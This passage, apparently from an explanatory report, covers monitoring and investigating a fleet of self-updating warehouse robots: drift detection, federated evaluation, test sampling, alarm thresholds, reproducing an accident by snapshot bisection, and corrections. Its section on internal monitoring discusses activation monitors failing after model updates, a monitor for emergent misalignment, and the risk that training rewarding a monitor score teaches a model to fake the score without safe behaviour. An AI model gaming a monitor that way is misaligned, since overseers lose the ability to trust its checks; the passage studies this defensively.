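Medians work better than averages here because a few extreme units hardly affect them. If the typical warehouse robot disagrees with the release on 4% of scenes and the median distance from that figure is 1 percentage point, a robot at 12% has z = 8. In the experiments, the researchers gave one device noisy, rotated or blurred images, and it stood out clearly from the other nine. But when the devices' data differed strongly from the start, several devices with uncorrupted data also stayed far from the rest. A warehouse robot may therefore score high only because it works in a cold store.

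Repeating the comparison reduces false alarms. In *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026), the program flags a device only if its weights are among the most unusual in at least four of five short training runs. Devices with corrupted data were among the most unusual in four or five runs, and other devices in at most two.

The company should compare each robot first with robots that do similar work and then with the release. Comparing the robots in the cold store with one another can show that one of them is unusual. But if they have all learned to force boxes, they will all look normal beside one another, and only the comparison with the release will show the problem.

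### Federated evaluation

Customers may refuse to let images leave the warehouse. In federated evaluation, the company sends the test to the robots, and each robot returns only its scores. The Google team's version has five steps:

1. The phone divides its stored text by time, with the oldest 80% for training and the newest 20% for testing.
2. It measures the shared model's accuracy on the test part.
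3. It trains a personal copy on the training part.
4. It measures the personal copy on the same test part.
5. It sends the change in accuracy to a server, which combines the reports from many phones into a histogram.

In these trials, users never saw the personal models' suggestions, so a bad setting could not harm anyone. A system can use the same measurements to accept a personal model only if it performs better than the shared one on that user's phone.

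Companies have built such tests into their products. The system in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) stores application data on the device, deletes it if the user opts out, and sends evaluation results through encrypted channels. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025) is a case study in which devices compared a new app-selection model with its predecessor.

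Privacy protection can make the worst units harder to find. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2022) shows how to calculate standard measures of accuracy across many devices with privacy guarantees and without collecting the correct answers in one place. The errors in these measures shrink as more devices take part, so the method suits a large fleet better than a site with five robots. But if the server receives only a total, that total can hide 20 dangerous robots. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a Google system that summarises device reports with order statistics (such as percentiles) as well as averages. Percentiles can show that bad units exist, but not which ones they are. To find them, the company could send every robot a limit, and each robot could flag itself for inspection if its score is worse. In a warehouse,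 the sensitive data are usually the images, so customers may agree to let each robot report its score along with its identity.

Federated evaluation also needs correct answers on the device. A keyboard gets them when the user types the next word. A robot can usually detect whether a pick succeeded, but it has no such signal for whether it should have called for help.

### How many robots to test

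Every robot can run the stored scenes every night. But a physical test of 300 picks takes nearly a third of a robot's working day, so the company has to choose which robots to test physically.

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 robots have a fault that the trial always detects. If the company tests n robots at random, it misses all 20 with probability

(2,000 − n)/2,000 × (1,999 − n)/1,999 × … × (1,981 − n)/1,981.

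The chance of missing the fault falls below 5% at n = 277, which takes about 83 robot-days. If only one robot is faulty, the company has to test 1,900 robots to have a 95% chance of finding it, which takes 570 robot-days. Sampling can therefore show that a fault is not widespread, but it is a poor way to find a single dangerous robot. If the trial detects the fault only half the time, the company needs to test about 555 robots instead of 277, and even testing the whole fleet once gives only a 50% chance of finding a single faulty robot.

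Testing the robots in turn works better than drawing a new random sample every day. With 67 trials a day, the company can test every robot within 30 days, which takes about 1% of the fleet's working time. With independent random samples of the same size, each robot would have a 36% chance of going untested for all 30 days. A robot that develops a fault the night after its trial could still keep it for a month under the rotation.

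The company can shorten that delay by testing risky robots more often. A robot that has gone many nights since its last reset is riskier because it has had more time to drift. Some sites are riskier than others, for example because they have new goods or because people work close to the robots. The company can also judge risk from a robot's disagreement rate on the probe set, which measures how far its behaviour has moved from the release the company tested.

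Suppose 200 robots score high on these factors and ten of the 20 faulty robots are among them. With 100 random trials, the company has a 64% chance of finding at least one faulty robot. If it runs 80 trials on the high-scoring group and 20 on the rest, the chance rises to 99.5%. But if it has misjudged the risk and all 20 faulty robots are among the rest, the chance falls to 20%. It would be zero if the company tested only the high-scoring group, so some trials should always go to robots that look safe.

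The company must also correct for this choice when it estimates the fault rate of the whole fleet. If four of the 80 risky robots fail and none of the 20 others do, 4% of the tested robots are faulty. But the risky group makes up only a tenth of the fleet, so the estimate for the fleet is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.5%. This estimate is uncertain, because 20 passes are compatible with a fault rate of up to 14% in the other group.

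### False alarms and retest triggers

A daily check with a 1% false alarm rate produces about 20 false alarms a day on 2,000 healthy robots. If two robots a day also develop a real fault and the check catches both, only two of the 22 alarms are real. Staff who keep finding nothing may start to ignore the alarms. Retesting the flagged robots on fresh scenes would reduce false alarms to about one every five days, provided that the two tests make independent errors. Their errors may not be independent if, for instance, a harmless scratch on a robot's camera disturbs both tests.

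The company can set its alarm thresholds according to how many alarms its staff can handle. If they have time to examine five healthy robots a day, the false alarm rate for all checks together can be 5/2,000 = 0.25% per robot per day. With five kinds of check, each gets 0.05%. If healthy robots fail 1% of the 300 stored scenes, the alarm for that check can be set at 11 failures, which a healthy robot reaches on about 0.03% of nights. A robot that fails 5% of scenes reaches this threshold on 89% of nights, but one that fails 2% does so on only 4%.

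Adding up evidence over several nights can catch the smaller fault. Chauvin and colleagues suggest a standard method for this, the CUSUM chart. Each night the company could add the number of failures to a running total and subtract 4.5, resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. A healthy robot averages three failures a night, so its total usually stays near zero. A robot that averages six failures gains about 1.5 a night and passes a limit of 10 in roughly a week. The method needs different scenes each night, because a robot that keeps failing the same three scenes provides no new evidence.

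Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial services and reported a change only if it was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that service's recent average. A company can apply the same two conditions to its fleet. Comparing a robot with its own recent average prevents repeated alarms about a noisy camera but misses a slow decline, so the company also needs a fixed limit measured from the release, as in the acceptance test for updates.

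The Oxford Martin article proposes requiring such limits. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Nobody has yet worked out this proposal fully, and the right distance is hard to choose. The company could start from its simulations before release. If the simulated robots disagreed with the release on at most 8% of scenes, a real robot at 9% has reached a state that those simulations did not cover.

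Other events should trigger a retest even if every score looks normal:

| Trigger | Retest |
|---|---|
| A new adapter, every night | The stored scenes |
| Thirty days since the last physical test | 300 real picks |
| Disagreement with the release above the limit | A larger probe set, with a person reviewing the differences |
| A repair, a move or new packaging | Real picks with the goods concerned |
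| A rise in damage or in interventions by the fixed limiter | Removal from service, then real picks |
| A confirmed fault in another robot | Scenes that reproduce that fault, on the whole fleet |

The last trigger is especially useful because robots with the same update rule may have learned the same behavior. Once investigators know that robot 1417 forces boxes into full shelves, they can test all 2,000 robots on 50 scenes of full shelves that night. The company does not have to rely on a random sample to find any others that do the same.

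### Monitoring what happens inside the model

All these methods test behaviour, and no set of tests can cover every situation. Checking the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour, as the Oxford Martin article proposes, could fill some of the gaps. If 50 internal features produce refusals, an inspector could check those after every batch of training instead of trying thousands of requests. According to the article, researchers do not yet have mature tools for tracking such mechanisms as a unit learns.

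Researchers also disagree about what to monitor. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's summary of the dispute about refusal, one group found that a single direction in the model's internal activity controlled refusal in 13 open models, but others have found several directions or a more widely distributed pattern. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction moves during ordinary instruction training in every model tested, and moves most at the start. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a monitor built on the original model could still work after a direction had moved substantially, so such movement need not mean that the model has lost anything.

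Activation monitors are the most practical tool so far. They are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to recognise, for example, a harmful request. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained monitors on two language models, updated the models and tested the unchanged monitors in 2,520 combinations of model, monitor and update. The tests measured AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses.

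| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression only | 1–3% of cases | None |
| Adapter | 43% | 14% |
| Adapter on a compressed model | 54% | 14% |

Monitors for private data were the most fragile, and those for refusal the least. The updated model usually still contained the information in a different form, and retraining monitors on that model typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled data. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models and calculated a conversion from the new internal activity to the old. In a follow-up test, this repaired all 111 monitors that needed it, counting a monitor as repaired if it recovered at least half of the loss or reached an AUC above 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes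 internal activity by its relation to a fixed set of examples, which made monitors less likely to go out of date.

Duan recommends rechecking the monitors after every change to the weights. In the warehouse fleet, that means 730,000 rechecks a year. He also trained a program to predict which monitors would fail, so that testers could check those first. When testers could check only 30% of the cases, they found more of the failures using its ranking than using simpler methods, by up to 38 percentage points. Duan regards such predictions as a way to set priorities, not as a substitute for testing.

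In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect harmful learning. Training a model on narrow but harmful material, such as bad financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Every ten training steps, the researchers measured how far the model's internal activity had moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They used these measurements to predict whether more than 6% of the model's answers would be misaligned. Across 468 saved versions of four models, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

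The pattern of change in a model's internal activity mattered more than the size of the change. In a test with advice about extreme sports, harmless training moved one model's internal activity 72% as far as dangerous training did. Simply limiting how far internal activity can drift would therefore stop a lot of useful learning.

The monitor rarely gave early warning in the experiment. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same check in 16 and later in four. It also depended heavily on calibration. On a larger model, one version missed every dangerous state until the researchers recalibrated it, and then it missed 16.4%. The monitor did not work reliably on models already misaligned when monitoring began. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using it as a lightweight signal that a behavioural test is due. Even this use would require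 care in a large fleet, since a 2% false alarm rate would mean 40 unnecessary tests a night for 2,000 units.

The company should also keep any internal monitor out of the robots' training. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the original monitors got worse when training could change the activity they scored. If the update rule rewards a robot for a good monitor score, the robot may learn to produce the score without the safe behaviour. The experiments all used language models, and most involved a single round of training. An operator who wants to monitor a gripping adapter's internal activity would first have to show that the method works after hundreds of nightly updates.

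## Reproducing an incident and correcting the fleet

After robot 1417's box falls on the worker at 14:05 on 9 March, the company has until that night's update to save the learned state that controlled the robot. It should work in this order:

1. Stop the robot and all its learning, including any background process that rewrites its notes.
2. Copy the complete learned state and the recordings before anyone resets, repairs or updates the robot.
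3. Replay the recorded inputs on a copy.
4. Run the same inputs on the release and on sibling robots.
5. Test earlier snapshots to find out when the behaviour began.
6. Test the rest of the fleet for the same behaviour.
7. Correct the cause and the affected robots, and retest them before they start learning again.

The robot should suspend its updates automatically after a safety event, but someone has to check that it did. A technician who resets the robot to get the warehouse running again may destroy the main evidence. The investigators should make two copies of the learned state, compare their hashes with the one the robot logged at 14:05, and run tests only on a copy. The other 1,999 robots are still working, so staff should keep them away from nearly full shelves until the company knows more.

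### Three grades of reproduction

An investigator can reproduce the same output bit for bit, the same behaviour at a similar rate, or the same cause.

| Grade | Records needed | What it shows | If the snapshot is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output, bit for bit | Snapshot, exact inputs, random seeds, software versions, type of processor | This state and these inputs produced this command | Possible only if the company can rebuild the state exactly |
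| Same behaviour at a similar rate | Snapshot and many relevant scenes | This state tends to force boxes into full shelves | Snapshots from the nights before and after give an estimate |
| Same cause | An earlier snapshot, the update log, and the training data or a good substitute | This kind of experience produces the habit | The company can show that the cause is possible, but has weaker evidence that it acted in this robot |

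An exact repeat is strong evidence that the recordings are complete, but it doesn't explain the accident. Every replay of 14:05 would produce the same push, without showing where the habit came from or how often it appears.

To measure how often the behavior appears, the investigators should try to reproduce the push, not the injury, because most boxes forced into a shelf may never fall. Suppose the log shows that robot 1417 met 40 full shelves in the week before the accident and forced a box into 12 of them, or 30%. The investigators run the snapshot on 50 stored scenes of full shelves, and it pushes in 15, which is also 30%, with a 95% range of about 19–44%. A single scene would have been a poor test, because a robot with this habit behaves normally 70% of the time. Even eight normal results in a row would occur about 6% of the time.

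If the snapshot is lost, the company may be able to rebuild it by repeating the training from the previous night's snapshot. A matching hash then confirms that the rebuilt state is correct. If all of the robot's snapshots are lost, tests on siblings can show that the update rule could produce the habit, but not that it did so in robot 1417.

### Why saved weights may not give the same output

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large language model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even with random word choice switched off. The answers, all about the physicist Richard Feynman, were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

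The differences came from the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The server's software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see. Engineers often blame such differences on parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got identical bits every time. When they used software that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this fix raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

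Later work shows that the overhead of making answers repeatable depends heavily on the engineering. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team reduced it from about 61.5% to 34.35%. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that one request for a repeatable answer could slow down ten others in the same batch, cutting total speed from 931 to 415 tokens a second. The LLM-42 system generates text with the usual fast software, then rechecks short stretches at a fixed batch shape and goes back if the results differ. It adds overhead only for requests that must be repeatable, and more than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding as a faster way to get repeatable answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large production model, describes specially written software that makes the overhead of generating text negligible.

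Besides batch size, another setting to record is the number of graphics processors that share a model. Answers can also change with that number, as Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

A robot that runs its model on its own processor usually handles one scene at a time, so its batch size doesn't vary. Investigators could introduce the problem by replaying 50 scenes together on a server, so they should replay the scenes one at a time, on the same type of processor and with the same software. If the robots at a site share a server, the company should log the batch size for every decision. It may not need to store the other robots' images, because Gond and colleagues found that most of this software gives the same result for an input whenever the batch has the same shape.

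Replay can also fail because the recording is missing something, such as a text note, a random seed or the model's memory of the preceding seconds. Small differences then add up, because the recorded images stop matching what the replayed robot would have seen. Investigators can avoid this by giving the model the recorded image at every step and comparing each command separately. To see where a different command would have led, they need a simulator or a real robot.

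### Repeating a night of training

To rebuild a lost state, the company has to repeat the training, because replaying decisions is not enough. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) did this in *ReplayAudit* for adapters on language models with 7–14 billion weights, and all 2,100 repeated training steps matched the originals bit for bit. They had to restore the weights, the optimiser's memory, the state of the random number generator, and the run's position in the training schedule and the data. They also had to use matching processors and software. Recording all this and running the arithmetic in a repeatable order slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13.4–49.9%, and the repeatable order caused almost all of the slowdown.

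Training is harder to repeat on a different type of processor. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) train with extra digits and round after each stage of the computation, which removes most small differences. Differences can remain when a value is close to a rounding boundary. For example, if values are rounded to one decimal place and one processor computes 0.2499 while another computes 0.2501, the first rounds to 0.2 and the second to 0.3. The original run therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the second run rounds them the same way.

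With this method, they trained an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million, and got identical results on three types of graphics processor. The original training took 1.2–1.4 times as long as usual, and the repeat took 1.3–1.7 times as long. For the language model, the log took up about 20 MB per training step, even though the repeat needed only about 20 of the logged choices per step. If each warehouse robot logged that much per step for 300 steps a night, the fleet would produce 12 TB of logs a night, about 3,000 times the size of its adapters.

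A rounding log is unnecessary if every type of processor does arithmetic in the same fixed order. *Verde* (2025) described a software library for this, and *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can repeat any step of that training on an ordinary computer, including one with an Apple processor, and check that the result matches exactly. But the training ran about five times slower than with optimised software. For the warehouse fleet, it would be cheaper to keep a few spare robot computers of each type, along with every version of the software.

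### Comparing the robot with the release and its siblings

Running the same 50 scenes on the release shows whether the fault is new. If the release also forces boxes into full shelves, robot 1417 did not learn the habit in service, and the whole fleet may have it. If the release behaves normally, learning is the likely cause, but stored scenes bypass the robot's camera and arm. The investigators can test these by exchanging adapters between robot 1417 and its neighbour, robot 1418, in a closed area with empty boxes:

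| Adapter | Robot | Boxes forced into full shelves |
|---|---|---|
| 1417 | 1417 | 15 of 50 |
| 1417 | 1418 | 14 of 50 |
| 1418 | 1417 | 1 of 50 |
| Release | 1417 | 0 of 50 |

In this invented result, the habit appears on whichever robot runs the adapter. If robot 1417 forced boxes with every adapter, the investigators should look for a physical fault, such as a loose camera. If it did so only with its own adapter, and that adapter worked normally on robot 1418, learning and hardware probably caused the fault together. For example, the adapter may have learned to compensate for a crooked camera that someone has since straightened.

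### Finding the night of change

Suppose the company last reset robot 1417 on 1 November and has kept the 128 nightly snapshots since then. The release does not have the habit, but snapshot 128, which was controlling the robot at the time of the accident, does, so the habit first appeared in one of the 128 snapshots. Programmers use a method called bisection to find which one. Testing the middle snapshot rules out half of them, and repeating this with the remaining half finds the right one in seven tests, because 2⁷ = 128.

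| Test | Snapshot | First day of use | Result | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4 January | Healthy | 65–128 |
| 2 | 96 | 5 February | Faulty | 65–96 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 January | Healthy | 81–96 |
| 4 | 88 | 28 January | Faulty | 81–88 |
| 5 | 84 | 24 January | Faulty | 81–84 |
| 6 | 82 | 22 January | Healthy | 83–84 |
| 7 | 83 | 23 January | Faulty | 83 |

Snapshot 83 came from the night after work on 22 January, so the investigators should look at that day's data first.

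Each test has to be reliable, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If every test had a 5% chance of error, all seven would be right only 70% of the time. The investigators can test each snapshot on 50 scenes and count it as faulty if it pushes in five or more of them. If healthy snapshots push in 1% of scenes and faulty ones in 30%, each test has only about a 0.02% chance of error.

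Bisection assumes that a fault persists once it has appeared. But a robot may lose a habit when it stops meeting full shelves and learn it again later. Suppose the habit is present in snapshots 40–70, absent in 71–100 and present again from 101. Snapshot 64 is faulty, so the search moves to the earlier half and ends at snapshot 40. The robot did learn the habit that night, but the search misses the later change, at snapshot 101, that led to the accident. If the earlier episode had covered snapshots 20–30 instead, the search would find snapshot 101 and miss the first appearance.

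Testing all 128 snapshots avoids this problem. It takes 6,400 scenes, which a computer could run in under two hours at one second each. With real picks, it would take more than six robot-days, while bisection would take about a third of a day. Testing every eighth snapshot is a compromise that takes 16 tests and finds any episode that lasts at least eight nights. Three more tests then locate each change. The investigators should also plot the rate of pushing for each snapshot. If it rises slowly from 1% to 30% over two months, no single night caused the habit, and bisection finds only the night when the rate crossed the threshold.

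### From the night to the cause

Suppose the update log shows that on 22 January, when the warehouse was short of space, a worker used the manual controls to push 14 boxes into full shelves. The update rule counted all 14 as successful picks because it checked only that the gripper was empty afterwards.

This explanation is plausible but needs testing. The best test would repeat that night's training from snapshot 82 with the 14 picks marked as failures, but the robot keeps images for only 30 days, so it deleted the 22 January images about two weeks before the accident. The company can instead put snapshot 82 on a test robot, push boxes into full shelves by hand and record new images. It can then train ten copies with the pushes marked as successes and ten with them marked as failures, varying the random choices.

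If nine of the first ten copies develop the habit and none of the other ten do, the company has shown that the false success marks can cause it, without reproducing the original training. This does not prove that the same thing happened on 22 January, but the log and the date of the change make that likely.

### Finding other affected robots

The company can now test all 2,000 robots on the 50 full-shelf scenes overnight. With the threshold of five pushes, a healthy fleet would produce less than one false alarm on average, so nearly all the robots that fail will have the habit. Looking for adapters with similar weights would be less reliable, because two robots can learn the same habit in different ways.

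Suppose 12 other robots fail. Bisection finds the night when each one changed, and the pattern narrows down the cause:

- If the robots are at several sites and all changed on the same night, they probably received the same bad update or setting.
- If they are at one site and changed within a few days, a local practice is the likely cause.
- If they changed on different nights at different sites, the update rule probably learns the habit from ordinary work, and more robots will follow.

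The last pattern is the most worrying because a robot that passes tonight may fail next week. The company should repeat the test every night until it corrects the update rule.

### Comparing the corrections

| Correction | What the robot loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a text memory | One fact or instruction | Other notes, or the weights, may contain the same lesson |
| Roll back to snapshot 82 | Everything it learned on the last 46 nights | It can learn the habit again |
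| Return to the release | Everything it learned on all 128 nights | It can learn the habit again |
| Repeat the training without the bad examples | Ideally, only what it learned from those examples | Needs all the data from the 46 nights |
| Train on correct examples | Possibly some other skills | May hide the habit without removing it |
| Approximate unlearning | Possibly related skills | Hard to check, and later training may bring the habit back |

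Deleting a note works only if the robot learned the habit from text. There is no equally simple way to remove one lesson from the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article compares this to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do it reliably. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights to try to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. This can help when the company has no clean snapshot, but passing the full-shelf test does not prove that the lesson is gone. Repeating the training without those examples is more reliable, but robot 1417 has only 30 days of images, and every snapshot from those days already contains the habit.

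Rollback is the best immediate correction for robot 1417, because the company has tested snapshot 82 and knows it is healthy, but rolling back does not remove the cause. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a similar problem in training very large models, where rolling back after a sudden rise in error helped only until the error rose again, and the developers had to change the training method. The warehouse company likewise has to change the success check so that a pick into an overfull shelf counts as a failure. It should also exclude manual pushes from the training data.

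Every correction needs a new test, however small the change looks. In their in-cell experiments, Liu and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights to new codes lowered average test accuracy by about 0.8 points, whether 1.2% or 34.6% of the codes changed.

The company should therefore run the usual acceptance test, the full-shelf scenes and the tests of older skills on each corrected robot. It also has to test the new success check by letting copies learn from pushes into full shelves over several weeks of simulated nights. If the habit does not return, the company can send the new update rule to a few robots first, then to the rest. It should keep the accident snapshot even after correcting the robot, because an insurer or court may want to test it.

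### Incidents on record

There appears to be no public record of investigators tracing an accident to weights that one unit of a fleet learned after release. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because few such fleets seem to exist, and an operator without snapshots of the weights might blame an accident on a sensor or a worker and never discover that learning contributed.

The closest well-documented case is the 1967 crash of an X-15, an American rocket plane for research at extreme speeds and altitudes. It involved no neural network, but the aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains during flight. According to NASA's *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft went out of control on 15 November at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. It came out of a spin into an upside-down dive, and the controller then went into a sustained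 oscillation. The aircraft broke up, and the pilot, Michael Adams, died.

The X-15-3 was the only X-15 with this controller, so investigators had no matching aircraft to compare it with. Decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the conditions behind its abnormal behaviour in a simulation, using detailed models of the aircraft and the original controller (*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*). They could do this without a saved copy of the controller's state because the controller followed known equations. A few equations can't describe an adapter with a million learned parameters, so investigators would need its saved state or a way to rebuild it.

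The controller was only one contributing factor. Adams had been using manual control and trying to complete a precise pointing task, and ground control assured him that he was in good shape 36 seconds before he reported the spin. An investigation of the adaptive system alone would have missed these human contributions.

### Who is responsible

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article points out that harm from a learning machine may come from its original training, later learning or both. The tests above can often separate these causes, but they cannot show how to divide responsibility between people, especially if one firm makes the robots and another runs the warehouse.

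In the case of robot 1417, the maker wrote a success check that looked only at the gripper, the operator let the shelves overfill, and a worker pushed in the boxes. Suppose the habit would not have developed without all three. Removing any one of them would then have prevented the accident, so no experiment can show that one party caused 50% of it and another 20%. It is more useful to ask who could have foreseen the problem and had the power to prevent it:

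| Finding | Who was best placed to prevent the accident |
|---|---|
| The release already had the fault | The maker |
| The update rule learns the fault from ordinary work | The maker |
| Someone ignored alarms, skipped retests or changed a safety limit | The operator |
| A worker knowingly taught the robot a dangerous habit | The worker, though the maker and operator should expect some misuse |

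By this standard, the maker has most of the responsibility for robot 1417, because it could have predicted that workers in a hurry would push boxes into full shelves. The operator has some, because it allowed the practice. The worker has the least, because they had no reason to think that 14 pushes would teach the robot anything. A court may divide liability differently under the rules for defective products.

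The maker and operator may also disagree about what happened during training. Srivastava and colleagues offer a way to settle this with little computing. An auditor repeats the training and saves a hash of the weights at the same points as the maker did in the original run. The two sides compare the hashes from the midpoint, then from the midpoint of the half that contains the first difference, and so on until they find the interval where the runs diverged. A judge then has to check only that interval. The search works because, unlike a fault that comes and goes, a difference in the weights almost never disappears later in training. If the maker refuses to supply a value in time, it fails the audit.

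The auditor has to repeat the training because matching hashes show only that nobody has changed the stored records, not that the computation was correct (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026). In a test by Xia and colleagues, a training provider's records gave the size of one update as zero. That update was among ten steps the auditor had chosen at random to check. The auditor reran it, got about 0.085 and rejected the record. Such a check covers only the steps it repeats.

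A contract can prevent many of these disputes by stating who may change the update rule, who decides what counts as success, who must respond to alarms and who keeps the records. It should also let the operator stop a robot's learning immediately without the maker's permission, since the next update may overwrite the evidence.
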